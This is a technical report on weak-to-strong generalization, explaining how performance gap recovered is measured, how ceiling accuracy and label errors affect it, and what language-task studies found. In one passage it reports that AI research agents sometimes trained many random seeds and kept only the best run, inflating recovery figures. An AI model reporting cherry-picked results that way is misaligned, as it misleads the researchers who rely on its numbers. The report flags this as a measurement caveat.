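# Task difficulty and weak-to-strong recovery in language tasks, chess and reward modelling

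## How the experiment works and how recovery is measured

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable language model to outperform the less capable model whose answers it was trained on. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI applied the same training procedure to three kinds of task. They found that it recovered much of the performance gap between the weaker and stronger models on language tasks, less on chess puzzles, and little on reward modelling, which involves predicting which of two answers a person would prefer.

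Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, left open why recovery differs between the language tasks and reward modelling. An obvious guess is that recovery is lower on harder tasks. Testing this takes some care because both difficulty and recovery depend on how the experiment is set up.

### Why train a strong model on weak labels

The standard method for training chat assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on people to rate or compare answers. Further training then makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where a human reader could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong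 generalization* (2023), described people in that position as "weak supervisors". Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts from much the same worry, but by then models were already writing vast amounts of code.

In 2023 nobody could study the problem directly because no model was far enough beyond human ability. The OpenAI team therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one, on tasks with known correct answers. This makes the research cheap, because it needs no human raters and works with any pair of models of unequal ability. Wen, Qiu and colleagues repeated the procedure with small open models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report behind Anthropic's 2026 post, and each training run took less than two hours.

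Difficulty matters because weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks that are too hard for people to check. When people can check a model's work, they can write correct labels themselves and have little need for a technique that gets good behaviour out of bad labels. If recovery is high on easy tasks but low on hard ones, the technique fails on the tasks it is meant for.

The experiment may also overstate how well the technique would work on superhuman models, for two reasons given by Burns and colleagues. First, future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes, so they could learn to copy those mistakes. The strong models of 2023 had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models. Second, many of the test tasks, or something close to them, probably appeared in the strong models' training text,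 which could make the relevant ability unusually easy to bring out. Superhuman skills would not appear in training text the way simple science questions do. Both effects would raise measured recovery, and the second may raise it more on some tasks than on others.

### The procedure, step by step

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not been trained for any particular task. Finetuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from one task, each paired with a label, the answer the model should give. Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

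The experiment uses three families of tasks. The language family consists of 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted to two-way choices, for example whether a proposed answer to a science question is right or wrong. In the chess family, the model receives the moves of a game leading to a position from lichess.org's puzzle collection and has to produce the best next move. The reward-modelling family uses private data from the training of ChatGPT. The model receives a conversation with two candidate replies and has to predict which one the human rater preferred.

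The experimenters first split the training examples in half, keeping related items, such as two that share a question, in the same half. They then finetuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with correct labels. For chess, the first half was 50,000 puzzles.

The weak supervisor then answers the other half, and its answers become the weak labels. The data is split because a model can memorise items it has trained on. If it labelled those items, the labels would be more accurate than its real ability would produce.

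Weak labels can be hard or soft. A hard label is a single answer, such as a chess move or "yes". A soft label is a probability, such as a 70% chance that the answer is yes, so it also shows how uncertain the supervisor was. The chess labels were hard, each being the move the weak supervisor rated most likely. The language and reward-modelling labels were soft. A reward model gives each reply a score, and an S-shaped function called the sigmoid converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the second reply scores one point higher than the first, the soft label is a 73% chance that the rater preferred the second.

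Next, the experimenters finetune a large model, called the strong student, on the second half of the data, treating the weak labels as correct. This step is called naive finetuning if they add no special technique. The student never receives correct labels. On the language tasks, the experimenters stopped training early, when the student did best on a held-out set of examples, but these examples also had weak labels.

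It is odd that this should help at all. For a two-way question with soft label *y*, where the student gives probability *p*, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

and for any given *y* this is smallest when *p* = *y*. Training therefore pushes the student towards the supervisor's own probabilities, mistakes included. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) puts the oddity in numbers: how can a student that starts at 60% accuracy, trained by a supervisor at 70%, finish at 75%? Burns and colleagues noted that with unlimited data naive finetuning ought to produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor. In practice the data ran out well before that. The hope was that the large model already had most of the ability from pretraining and needed the weak labels mainly to indicate which task the trainer had in mind.

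The experimenters also finetune a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling accuracy. They then test the weak supervisor, the strong student and this last model on items none of them has trained on, and mark the answers against the correct labels.

Later work has kept to this outline. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same sequence before proposing changes to it. In the 2023 experiments, the details varied between task families. The language students went through their data twice, with early stopping. The chess students went through theirs five times and the reward-modelling students once, both without early stopping. The chess models also had to write out a move, while models in the other two families chose between two options. Differences in recovery between families could therefore be partly due to these settings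 as well as to task difficulty.

### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparing the families. Coin-flipping scores 50% on a two-way question and gets almost nowhere on a chess puzzle. A gain of five points is also a different achievement when the ceiling was six points away than when it was forty. Burns and colleagues therefore expressed the student's gain as a share of the gain that was available, and gave the ratio the name performance gap recovered, or PGR:

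$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the strong student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. On a test of 1,000 items, the student gets 150 more right than the supervisor, out of the 300 that correct labels would have added. PGR reflects only the net gain. It would be the same whether the student corrected 150 of the supervisor's mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 200 and got 50 items wrong that the supervisor had got right.

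A PGR of 1 means that training on the weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. A PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its supervisor, as it would if it copied the supervisor perfectly. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, concluded, somewhat counterintuitively, that recovery depends on the student not learning to reproduce the weak labels too well.

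A PGR below 0 means the student is worse than the model that labelled its data. With the supervisor at 60% and the ceiling at 90%, a student at 54% has a PGR of −0.2. Burns and colleagues found positive values almost everywhere, but the procedure doesn't guarantee them. One method from Anthropic's 2026 study reached 0.75 on checking answers to maths problems, but Anthropic reported that "it made matters worse" on checking code. Wen and colleagues said the method failed there because it relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained predictions, which were much poorer on code than on maths.

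PGR can exceed 1 when a student beats the ceiling, because the ceiling is only the score of a particular model after a particular round of training on a particular set of correct labels. Burns and colleagues described the ceiling as intuitively corresponding to everything the strong model knows, but a real training run may not reach that. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate which weak labels were reliable and kept only the ones it rated highest. On multiple-choice questions, one of their students reached 75.0%, against 74.8% for the same model trained on the same number of correct labels. Of the eight students they tested on these questions, only one beat its ceiling by a statistically significant amount, and five were indistinguishable from theirs.

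The experiment needs correct labels to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling model and to compute all three scores. Nobody would have these labels in the situation that motivates the research, so PGR can only be measured in experiments that simulate it. Burns and colleagues also acknowledged that they had checked their methods against correct labels many times while developing them. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

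Other researchers have adjusted the measure. EleutherAI replaced accuracy with ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" item a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" item. A model can therefore score well by ranking items correctly, even if its cutoff between yes and no is wrong. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes PGR in terms of error instead of accuracy, which leaves the ratio unchanged if error means the share of wrong answers. It also adds a second measure, the outperforming ratio, to check whether using the weak labels is better than doing without them. Training the weak supervisor requires some correct labels, and the strong model could be finetuned on those instead. The ratio divides the error of a strong model trained that way by the error of the strong student. In the example above, the student is wrong 25% of the time. If the few available correct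 labels would have brought the strong model to 80% accuracy, the ratio is 20/25, or 0.8 (taking the lowest achievable error to be zero). A ratio below 1 means the weak labels were the worse option, as they are here even though the student's PGR is 0.5.

The change most likely to mislead a reader is in *Trust Functions*, where Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a percentage called "recovery" that differs from PGR. Both measures use the same ceiling, but recovery measures the gain from the strong model's own accuracy before finetuning, while PGR measures it from the weak supervisor's accuracy. On their multiple-choice tests, a supervisor with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 43.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% without finetuning, 74.7% after naive finetuning on the supervisor's labels, and 81.2% after finetuning on correct labels. By their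 formula, the naively finetuned model recovered 0.9 points out of 7.4, or about 12%. By the 2023 formula, it recovered 31.6 points out of 38.1, a PGR of 0.83.

Nearly all of that 0.83 was already present before finetuning. The PGR formula doesn't include the strong model's performance before finetuning, so a high value may mean that the weak labels brought out much of the model's ability, or only that they did little harm.

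## What ceiling accuracy says about difficulty

The ceiling accuracy at the top of the PGR scale is also the most convenient measure of how hard a task is. If a strong model trained on correct labels still gets 25% of the test items wrong, the task looks harder than one on which the same model gets 5% wrong. Every weak-to-strong experiment already produces this number, so nobody has to ask people how hard they found the questions. Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) rated tasks in much the same way in *ChatGPT*. They compared ChatGPT with the best available system on each of 25 language tasks, and treated a task as harder if the best system's score was lower.

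Difficulty in this sense depends on both the task and the model. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted sentence still contains the information about whether its tone is positive, but a model that cannot decrypt the sentence cannot use that information. They therefore measure a dataset's difficulty for a given family of models by the number of bits by which the text reduces those models' uncertainty about the label, where fewer bits mean a harder dataset.

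On that view, it is fine for a ceiling to change from one student to the next. But this means the ceiling doesn't depend only on the task. It can be low because the questions are hard, because some of the test labels are wrong, or because the particular student lacks the capacity to do better.

### Wrong labels look like hard questions

A model is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the label, even if the label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how much this matters on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, using two independent efforts to relabel its 50,000 validation images. According to one, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong; according to the other, 15.7% are. Judged by accuracy, the hardest images are the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those that the first relabelling clearly settled, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11%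 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier could name anything present.

Some text datasets are worse. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the items it checked from two tests of translating English into formal logic. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 points. The language datasets in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments also contain errors. One of them, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatically acceptable or not. Ethayarajh and colleagues found wrong labels among the CoLA sentences that were hardest for BERT, an early language model. Those sentences include "Cynthia chewed.", which CoLA marks as unacceptable. A model with a ceiling accuracy of 85% on a dataset like this could be making far fewer than 15 real mistakes in a hundred.

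### One task, two ceilings

The effect of the student is easiest to see in a side experiment on ImageNet that Burns and colleagues ran in 2023. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The two strong students were pretrained with DINO, a method that uses unlabeled pictures. One used an older design, ResNet-50, and the other a more capable one, ViT-B/8. Burns and colleagues left both models unchanged and trained only a linear probe on each, a simple classifier that picks a category from the model's internal representation of a picture. The probes learned from AlexNet's labels on 40,000 validation images and were tested on the other 10,000.

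| Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The images, categories, supervisor and wrong labels were the same for both students, so the 11.2-point difference between their ceilings comes from the students and the training of their probes. The ResNet-50 student's lower ceiling therefore doesn't mean it had a harder task. The higher ceiling also came with the lower PGR, contrary to the guess that easier tasks have better recovery. The ViT-B/8 student gained more from AlexNet's labels, 7.6 points against 4.1, but it had a gap of 18.3 points to close instead of 7.1. It would have had to reach 67.2% to match the ResNet-50 student's PGR.

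This comparison is small, and the probes' training differed, with 20 passes through the data for ResNet-50 and 5 for ViT-B/8. Still, it shows that the ceiling does not depend on the task alone.

The ceiling also depends on the training method. On a subset of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 82% by finetuning on correct labels, but only 72% by training a linear probe on them. It also matters which dataset the correct labels come from, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found with reward models. On data like their training data, students trained with its method scored 0.11 points above their ceilings on average. On unfamiliar datasets, they fell 5.45 points short of a strong model trained on correct labels from those datasets. Weak supervision explains little of that shortfall, since a strong model trained on correct labels from the students' source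 data also fell 5.22 points short.

Ceiling accuracy is a fair guide to the relative difficulty of two tasks only if the same strong model was trained on both, with comparable training and labels of similar quality.

### How PGR responds to changes in the scores

PGR is one difference between accuracies divided by another. Changing every accuracy *a* to *ka + m* therefore leaves PGR the same, because *m* cancels in the subtractions and *k* in the division. The usual correction for guessing is a rescaling of this kind. On a two-way question it turns *a* into 2*a* − 1, which puts coin-flipping at 0 and a perfect score at 1. Accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% become 20%, 50% and 80%, and PGR is 0.5 before and after. Correcting for chance therefore does not make recovery on chess and on language tasks more comparable. It does affect how the ceilings compare. A ceiling of 75% is halfway between guessing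 and a perfect score on a yes-or-no task, but about three quarters of the way on chess puzzles, where accuracy from guessing is close to zero.

Random errors in the test labels also drop out. Suppose a share *r* of the labels on a yes-or-no test is wrong, and the errors fall at random. A model with true accuracy *a* gets credit for its right answers where the label is right, which is *a*(1 − *r*) of the test, and for its wrong answers where the label is wrong, which is (1 − *a*)*r*. Together these make

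$$r + a(1-2r).$$

This is another linear rescaling. With *r* = 0.2, accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% become 56%, 65% and 74%. The ceiling has dropped by 16 points, so the task looks much harder, but the student has still closed 9 points of an 18-point gap and PGR is still 0.5. If some tasks in a set have many label errors and others have few, their ceilings will differ partly for a reason that has no effect on PGR, and any real link between difficulty and recovery will look weaker than it is.

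All this assumes that the label errors affect the three models alike, and real errors often don't. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied the task of choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. They scored the same set of answers from each system against the original labels, a 2022 correction, and their own further correction by professional lexicographers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 85.4% on the original labels to 95.6% on the final ones. BEM, an older specialised system, gained only 3.1 points, and SANDWiCH, a newer one, lost 1.4.

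Putting some of these scores into the PGR formula shows how much such errors could distort it. This is only arithmetic, since none of the systems learned from another. With BEM standing in for the weak supervisor and GPT-5.5 for the ceiling model, ConSeC and Gemma 4 26B each have a PGR of 0.59 on the original labels, where both scored 81.8%. On the final labels, ConSeC's PGR is 0.33 and Gemma's is 0.61. A panel of GPT-5.5 variants chose which labels the lexicographers would review, which may have favoured GPT-5.5. But the panel had no part in the 2022 labels, and on those ConSeC's PGR was already 0.39 and Gemma's 0.63.

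Label errors that follow a pattern could lower PGR in a weak-to-strong experiment. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced many wrong labels to mechanical labelling rules and to mistakes copied from older datasets. The ceiling model trains on labels from the same source as the test labels, so it can learn such a pattern and score higher by repeating it. The student is exposed to the pattern only through the weak supervisor's answers, so it will probably learn less of it.

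PGR also changes if accuracy is converted to a nonlinear scale. One common alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of *a*/(1 − *a*), which gives more weight to gains near 100%, whereas accuracy weights every extra correct answer equally. Neither scale is the true one. In log-odds, 60%, 75% and 90% become 0.41, 1.10 and 2.20, and the same student has recovered about 0.39 of the gap instead of half. With 20% of the test labels wrong, that figure becomes 0.47, so random label noise changes PGR in log-odds, though not in accuracy. The ROC AUC scores that EleutherAI used are not a linear function of accuracy either, so its PGR values are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

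Because the ceiling is in the denominator of PGR, a higher ceiling lowers recovery for any student that beats its supervisor, as long as the other two scores stay the same. With the supervisor at 60% and the student at 75%, PGR is 0.75 if the ceiling is 80%, 0.5 if it is 90%, and 0.375 if it is 100%. Easier tasks usually raise both the ceiling and the supervisor's accuracy, and a more accurate supervisor can lower PGR too. With the student still at 75% and the ceiling at 90%, raising the supervisor from 60% to 70% cuts PGR from 0.5 to 0.25. If recovery is higher on easier tasks, it is because the students' accuracy rose enough to outweigh these effects.

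A mistake in measuring the ceiling has the same effect. If the measured ceiling is two points too high by chance, the task looks easier than it is and its PGR is too low. Across many tasks, such errors create a negative correlation between ceiling accuracy and PGR even when the two are unrelated. One remedy is to train two copies of the strong model on correct labels, then estimate difficulty from one copy's score on half of the test items and calculate PGR using the other copy's score on the remaining half.

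### Error bars on a ratio

If the student's measured accuracy is off by one point, PGR is off by 0.03 when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points, and by 0.10 when the gap is 10. Errors in the other two scores matter as well. Write *w*, *s* and *c* for the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, and put a Δ in front of a quantity for a small error in it. Then

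$$\Delta\text{PGR} \approx \frac{\Delta s - \text{PGR}\cdot\Delta c - (1-\text{PGR})\cdot\Delta w}{c-w}.$$

When PGR is 0.5, an error in the ceiling accuracy or the supervisor's accuracy changes PGR half as much as the same error in the student's accuracy. An equal error in all three cancels out. This is a good reason to give all three models the same test, because an unusually easy batch of items then raises all three scores.

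Test size limits how small these errors can be. For a model with a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 1.9 points on 500 items and 0.6 on 5,000. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compared two such tests of mathematics problems. On 500 problems the weak supervisor scored 11.4% and the ceiling model 19.6%. On the larger test they scored 9.34% and 20.12%, so the gap between them, which is the denominator of PGR, grew by nearly a third, from 8.2 points to 10.8. The paper describes the small test as reliable enough for PGR. It may be reliable enough to show that a method works, but a denominator that changes this much is a poor basis for ranking tasks by recovery.

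Published error margins on PGR can be too narrow. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives one student's accuracy as 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR as 0.421 ± 0.042. With the ceiling at 0.898, these figures imply a gap of about 0.21 between the supervisor and the ceiling. Dividing the student's margin of 0.009 by that gap gives 0.042, the same as the published margin on PGR. That margin therefore seems to include variation in the student's accuracy but not in the supervisor's or the ceiling's.

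In the ImageNet experiment, the two PGR values differ by 0.16. If the errors in all the accuracies were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.09. It is probably smaller because every model was tested on the same 10,000 images, but this estimate leaves out variation between training runs. The ViT-B/8 student's lower recovery is therefore likely but not certain. The difference between the ceilings is far too large to be due to chance.

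Picking the best result biases PGR upward. In 2026, Wen and colleagues had AI agents work on the problem, and the agents sometimes trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the highest-scoring one. A lucky seed that adds one point raises PGR three times as much on a 10-point gap as on a 30-point gap. Wen and colleagues had deliberately chosen a pair of models with a large gap.

PGR has no meaning when there is no gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. EleutherAI excluded four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling model all had a ROC AUC above 0.999. Three were about ethics, and the fourth was OpenBookQA, a science question set. Excluding them was sensible, but it removes the easiest tasks from any comparison of difficulty with recovery.

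### Other ways to rate a task

The weak supervisor's accuracy shows how good the weak labels are, and it relates more directly than the ceiling to the practical worry about tasks that are too hard to label. It also gives the right result in the ImageNet experiment, since AlexNet's score was the same for both students. But it doesn't show how much better the strong model could do, because the ceiling above a supervisor with 60% accuracy may be 65% or 95%. Because the supervisor's accuracy is part of the PGR formula, errors in measuring it can also produce a false correlation with PGR, just as errors in measuring the ceiling can.

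Zero-shot accuracy, the strong model's score when it gets a prompt and no training examples, measures how much of the ability a prompt alone can elicit. PGR is calculated without it, which makes it a cleaner measure to compare with recovery. It tends to fall faster than the best achievable score as tasks get harder. Kocoń and colleagues found that ChatGPT, given prompts with few or no examples, did about 25% worse than the best systems on average. The shortfall was greater on tasks where those systems scored low, such as recognising emotions. Zero-shot accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. Philippov and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the template moved scores by about 5 points. Some models, such as the DINO students, have no zero-shot score because they had never seen a category name and so could not be asked for one.

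Agreement between people shows whether the questions have settled answers. When three lexicographers independently reviewed the word-meaning items that the model panel had disputed, their agreement was 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When Philippov and colleagues merged dictionary senses that were close in meaning, both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy rose. The sentences were no easier to read, but the original labels had required distinctions that experts could not make consistently, which kept the ceiling low. Emotion recognition may be similar, since people often disagree about what a text makes them feel.

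People can still all agree on the answer to a question that models get wrong, so high agreement does not make a task easy for a model. As Ethayarajh and colleagues describe, researchers have often compared the best model's score with people's and called a dataset harder the further the model lags behind. This works less well now that models have caught up on many tests. With the merged senses, for example, Philippov and colleagues found that a leading model scored within the range of agreement among the experts. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates the difficulty of single items from the answers of many models, and these ratings can also shift as the models improve.

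## Recovery on language classification tasks

If difficulty affects recovery, the effect should show up among the language tasks. The 22 language datasets shared the same models, settings and kind of answer, so a difference in PGR between two of them is easier to attribute to the tasks than a difference between task families.

### From multiple choice to yes or no

The datasets that Burns and colleagues used in 2023 cover tasks including tweet sentiment, school science (SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ, QuAIL), grammar and four kinds of moral judgment. Many were originally multiple choice. The experimenters paired each multiple-choice question with its candidate answers one at a time and labelled each pair as right or wrong. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a four-option question with one right answer became two items. The model therefore judges a single answer and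 cannot work by elimination. They also simplified ANLI, in which the original task is to decide whether one text implies, contradicts or leaves open another, to deciding whether the first text implies the second.

Where one label made up more than 55% of a dataset, the experimenters dropped items at random until the two labels were equally common. Guessing therefore scores 50% on every test. They also replaced each model's last layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with one that has two outputs.

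### What naive finetuning recovered

The models spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so the experimenters could test many supervisor-student pairs on each dataset. They summarised each pair by its median PGR across the 22 datasets.

Even with very weak supervisors and students trained with vastly more compute, the median recovery from naive finetuning was more than 20% of the performance gap, and for the largest students it was often more than 50%. Burns and colleagues put typical recovery at about half for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 (2019). With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it was about 25%.

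PGR rose with both supervisor size and student size. A better supervisor or a higher ceiling lowers PGR unless the student improves enough to compensate. The larger language students improved enough, but the more capable image model in the ImageNet experiment did not.

When the median recovery is 25%, half of the datasets are at or below that figure, and some could be close to zero. The median would be the same whether the datasets with low recovery were the hardest ones or a random selection.

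### The confidence loss

To make the student less likely to copy its supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added what they called an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for being sure of its own answers. Write *y* for the supervisor's soft label, *p* for the student's probability of "yes", and CE(*p*, *y*) for the cross-entropy loss of naive finetuning. The new loss is

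$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(p, y) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p, \hat{y}),$$

where *ŷ* is the student's own answer, hardened to 1 or 0, and *α* sets how much weight that answer gets.

Training works through the data in batches of 32 items. For each batch, the student first gives its probabilities. The program then picks a threshold that exactly half of the probabilities exceed, and sets *ŷ* to 1 for the items above it and to 0 for the rest. Finally it adjusts the student to reduce the loss. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the two terms are equivalent to a single one with a blended label:

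$$L = \text{CE}\big(p,\ (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,\hat{y}\big).$$

If the supervisor gives an item a 30% chance of "yes" and the student gives it 80%, naive finetuning pushes the student down towards 30%, and so towards changing its answer. With *α* at 0.75 and the item in the upper half of its batch, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

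A high *α* from the start would give the student little chance to learn the task, so *α* begins at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, the weak labels dominate until *α* passes one half, after about 13% of training. Once *α* reaches 0.75, the blended label for any item the student labels "yes" is at least 0.75, even if the supervisor is certain the answer is "no".

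With a fixed cutoff of 50%, a student that leaned slightly towards "yes" on everything would be rewarded for always saying "yes". Setting the threshold so that the top half of each batch counts as "yes" prevents this, but it requires knowing that half of the correct answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues found that this balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but a significant difference in a few cases. They also considered it practical only for tasks with few possible answers, which rules out choosing a chess move.

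With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole performance gap even with the smallest supervisors. GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to the level of GPT-3.5.

The gains came mostly from supervisor-student pairs with a large gap in compute. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels. The higher *α* used for the largest students could explain part of the difference between large and small students.

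This pattern makes sense because the loss amplifies the student's existing leanings. It should help most when those leanings are better than the weak labels, which is most likely when the student is very large and the supervisor is very small. The method that Wen and colleagues saw fail on code in 2026 similarly depended on the strong model's own predictions.

Burns and colleagues also tried the simpler method of training only on the 5% to 20% of weak labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Which remedy works therefore depends partly on how hard the task is for the supervisor.

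### Easy and hard datasets within the family

Burns and colleagues published a graph of accuracy against student size for each of the 22 datasets. They replaced the dataset names with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality, so readers can see that a dataset was hard but not whether it was about ethics, grammar or science.

Burns and colleagues' graphs show how much difficulty varies among language classification tasks. The accuracy scale on one graph runs from 50% to 70%, so even the best model trained on correct labels got about 30% or more of its answers wrong. Another runs from 84% to 98%. A third runs from 80% to 90%, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling is at most about ten points, and small errors in accuracy have a large effect on PGR. Recovery is therefore measured least reliably on some of the easiest datasets.

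EleutherAI's replication used public models and named its datasets. The supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was Meta's Llama 3 8B. EleutherAI took the 22 datasets from the 2023 study, added a second version of SciQ and two other datasets, and left out the four on which every model was nearly perfect. PGR was positive on all 21 that remained. EleutherAI's standard training already included the confidence loss, with *α* at 0.5, so these results did not come from naive finetuning.

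Both groups published their scores for individual datasets as graphs, and EleutherAI's are in ROC AUC instead of accuracy. Neither listed the supervisor, student and ceiling accuracies needed to calculate a rank correlation between ceiling accuracy and PGR, so this report doesn't give one.

EleutherAI reported that results varied strongly between datasets. This was also true of its experiment with the confidence loss, which did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, a split at least that favourable would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI's statistical tests, which also account for the size of each difference, gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The likely reason is that the confidence loss helped a little on most datasets and hurt more on a few.

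The 2023 results suggest that the effect should be small for these models, because the large gains in 2023 came from much wider gaps in compute between supervisor and student. EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size. On those assumptions, Llama 3 8B corresponds to a student with less than one fifty-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the student has only about 250 times as much compute as its supervisor.

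EleutherAI tried several other changes, such as having the trained student relabel its own training data and training a fresh copy of the model on the new labels, or training the student only on items where its predictions were uncertain. None consistently improved recovery, and EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly all of the student's existing knowledge of these tasks. This could be true even where training on correct labels gives better results, because correct labels can also add new knowledge.

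### Evidence from 2025

Several papers from 2025 allow further comparisons. They do not support a simple rule that recovery falls as language tasks get harder.

The broadest study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used 15 of the 2023 datasets and 12 pairs of open models. The students had seven to nine billion parameters and all trained with the confidence loss. Supervisors averaged 79.2%, students 82.5% and ceiling models 86.3%, for a PGR of about 46%. On all 15 datasets, the average student beat the average supervisor but fell short of the ceiling.

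The choice of datasets and models makes these results look tidier than they might have been. The experimenters dropped HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation of a text, because both weak and strong models often scored below 60% on it. They also dropped three supervisors after finding that training on their labels made the student worse than before on some tasks. EleutherAI had removed the easiest datasets and this study removed a very hard one, which makes any link between difficulty and recovery harder to see.

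Unlike difficulty, the similarity between the supervisor's answers and the untrained student's did predict how much students gained. The experimenters measured similarity as agreement beyond what the two models' accuracies alone would produce. It depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models. Students gained most on tasks where similarity was low, with a correlation of −0.85. That figure overstates the relationship, because a student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to gain and may also differ from it more. After the experimenters controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation shrank to −0.35. Gain here is the improvement over the student's own starting accuracy, so it doesn't translate directly into PGR.

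Recovery was lower in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which tested text classification on data of a different kind from the training data.

| Supervisor and student | Training | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | Naive | 68.17% | 68.60% | 72.15% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | Confidence loss | 68.17% | 68.19% | 72.15% | 0.5% |
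| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | Naive | 66.34% | 67.69% | 70.78% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | Confidence loss | 66.34% | 67.12% | 70.78% | 17.6% |

The same kind of loss recovered far less when the ceilings were 71% to 72% than it had across the 15 datasets, where the ceiling was 86%. This fits the idea that harder tasks have lower recovery, but the change in the data is at least as likely to be the cause. The confidence loss did worse than naive finetuning for both pairs, and the students were again much smaller than GPT-4.

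On written maths problems, the order is reversed. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* compares GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with the much harder MATH. Without the paper's improvements, a Llama 3 student recovered 7% of the gap on GSM8K and 36% on MATH, while a DeepSeek student recovered 51% and 66%. The students solved 75% and 62% of the GSM8K problems but fewer than 20% of those in MATH.

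Neither comparison is strong. The published scores imply that the Llama supervisor was less than six points below its ceiling on GSM8K, so the 7% recovery is a gain of only 0.4 points. For the DeepSeek student on MATH, the standard error of its accuracy on 500 problems is about 1.7 points, equivalent to 20 percentage points of PGR. These tasks also require the model to work out an answer rather than judge one.

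Recovery on a single dataset can vary widely depending on how the data is split. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined several small models into one supervisor and tested it on SciQ as a yes-or-no task. GPT-2-large exceeded its ceiling when it learned from GPT-2-medium models on randomly split data, but students fell far short of their ceilings when the data was split into easy and hard questions.

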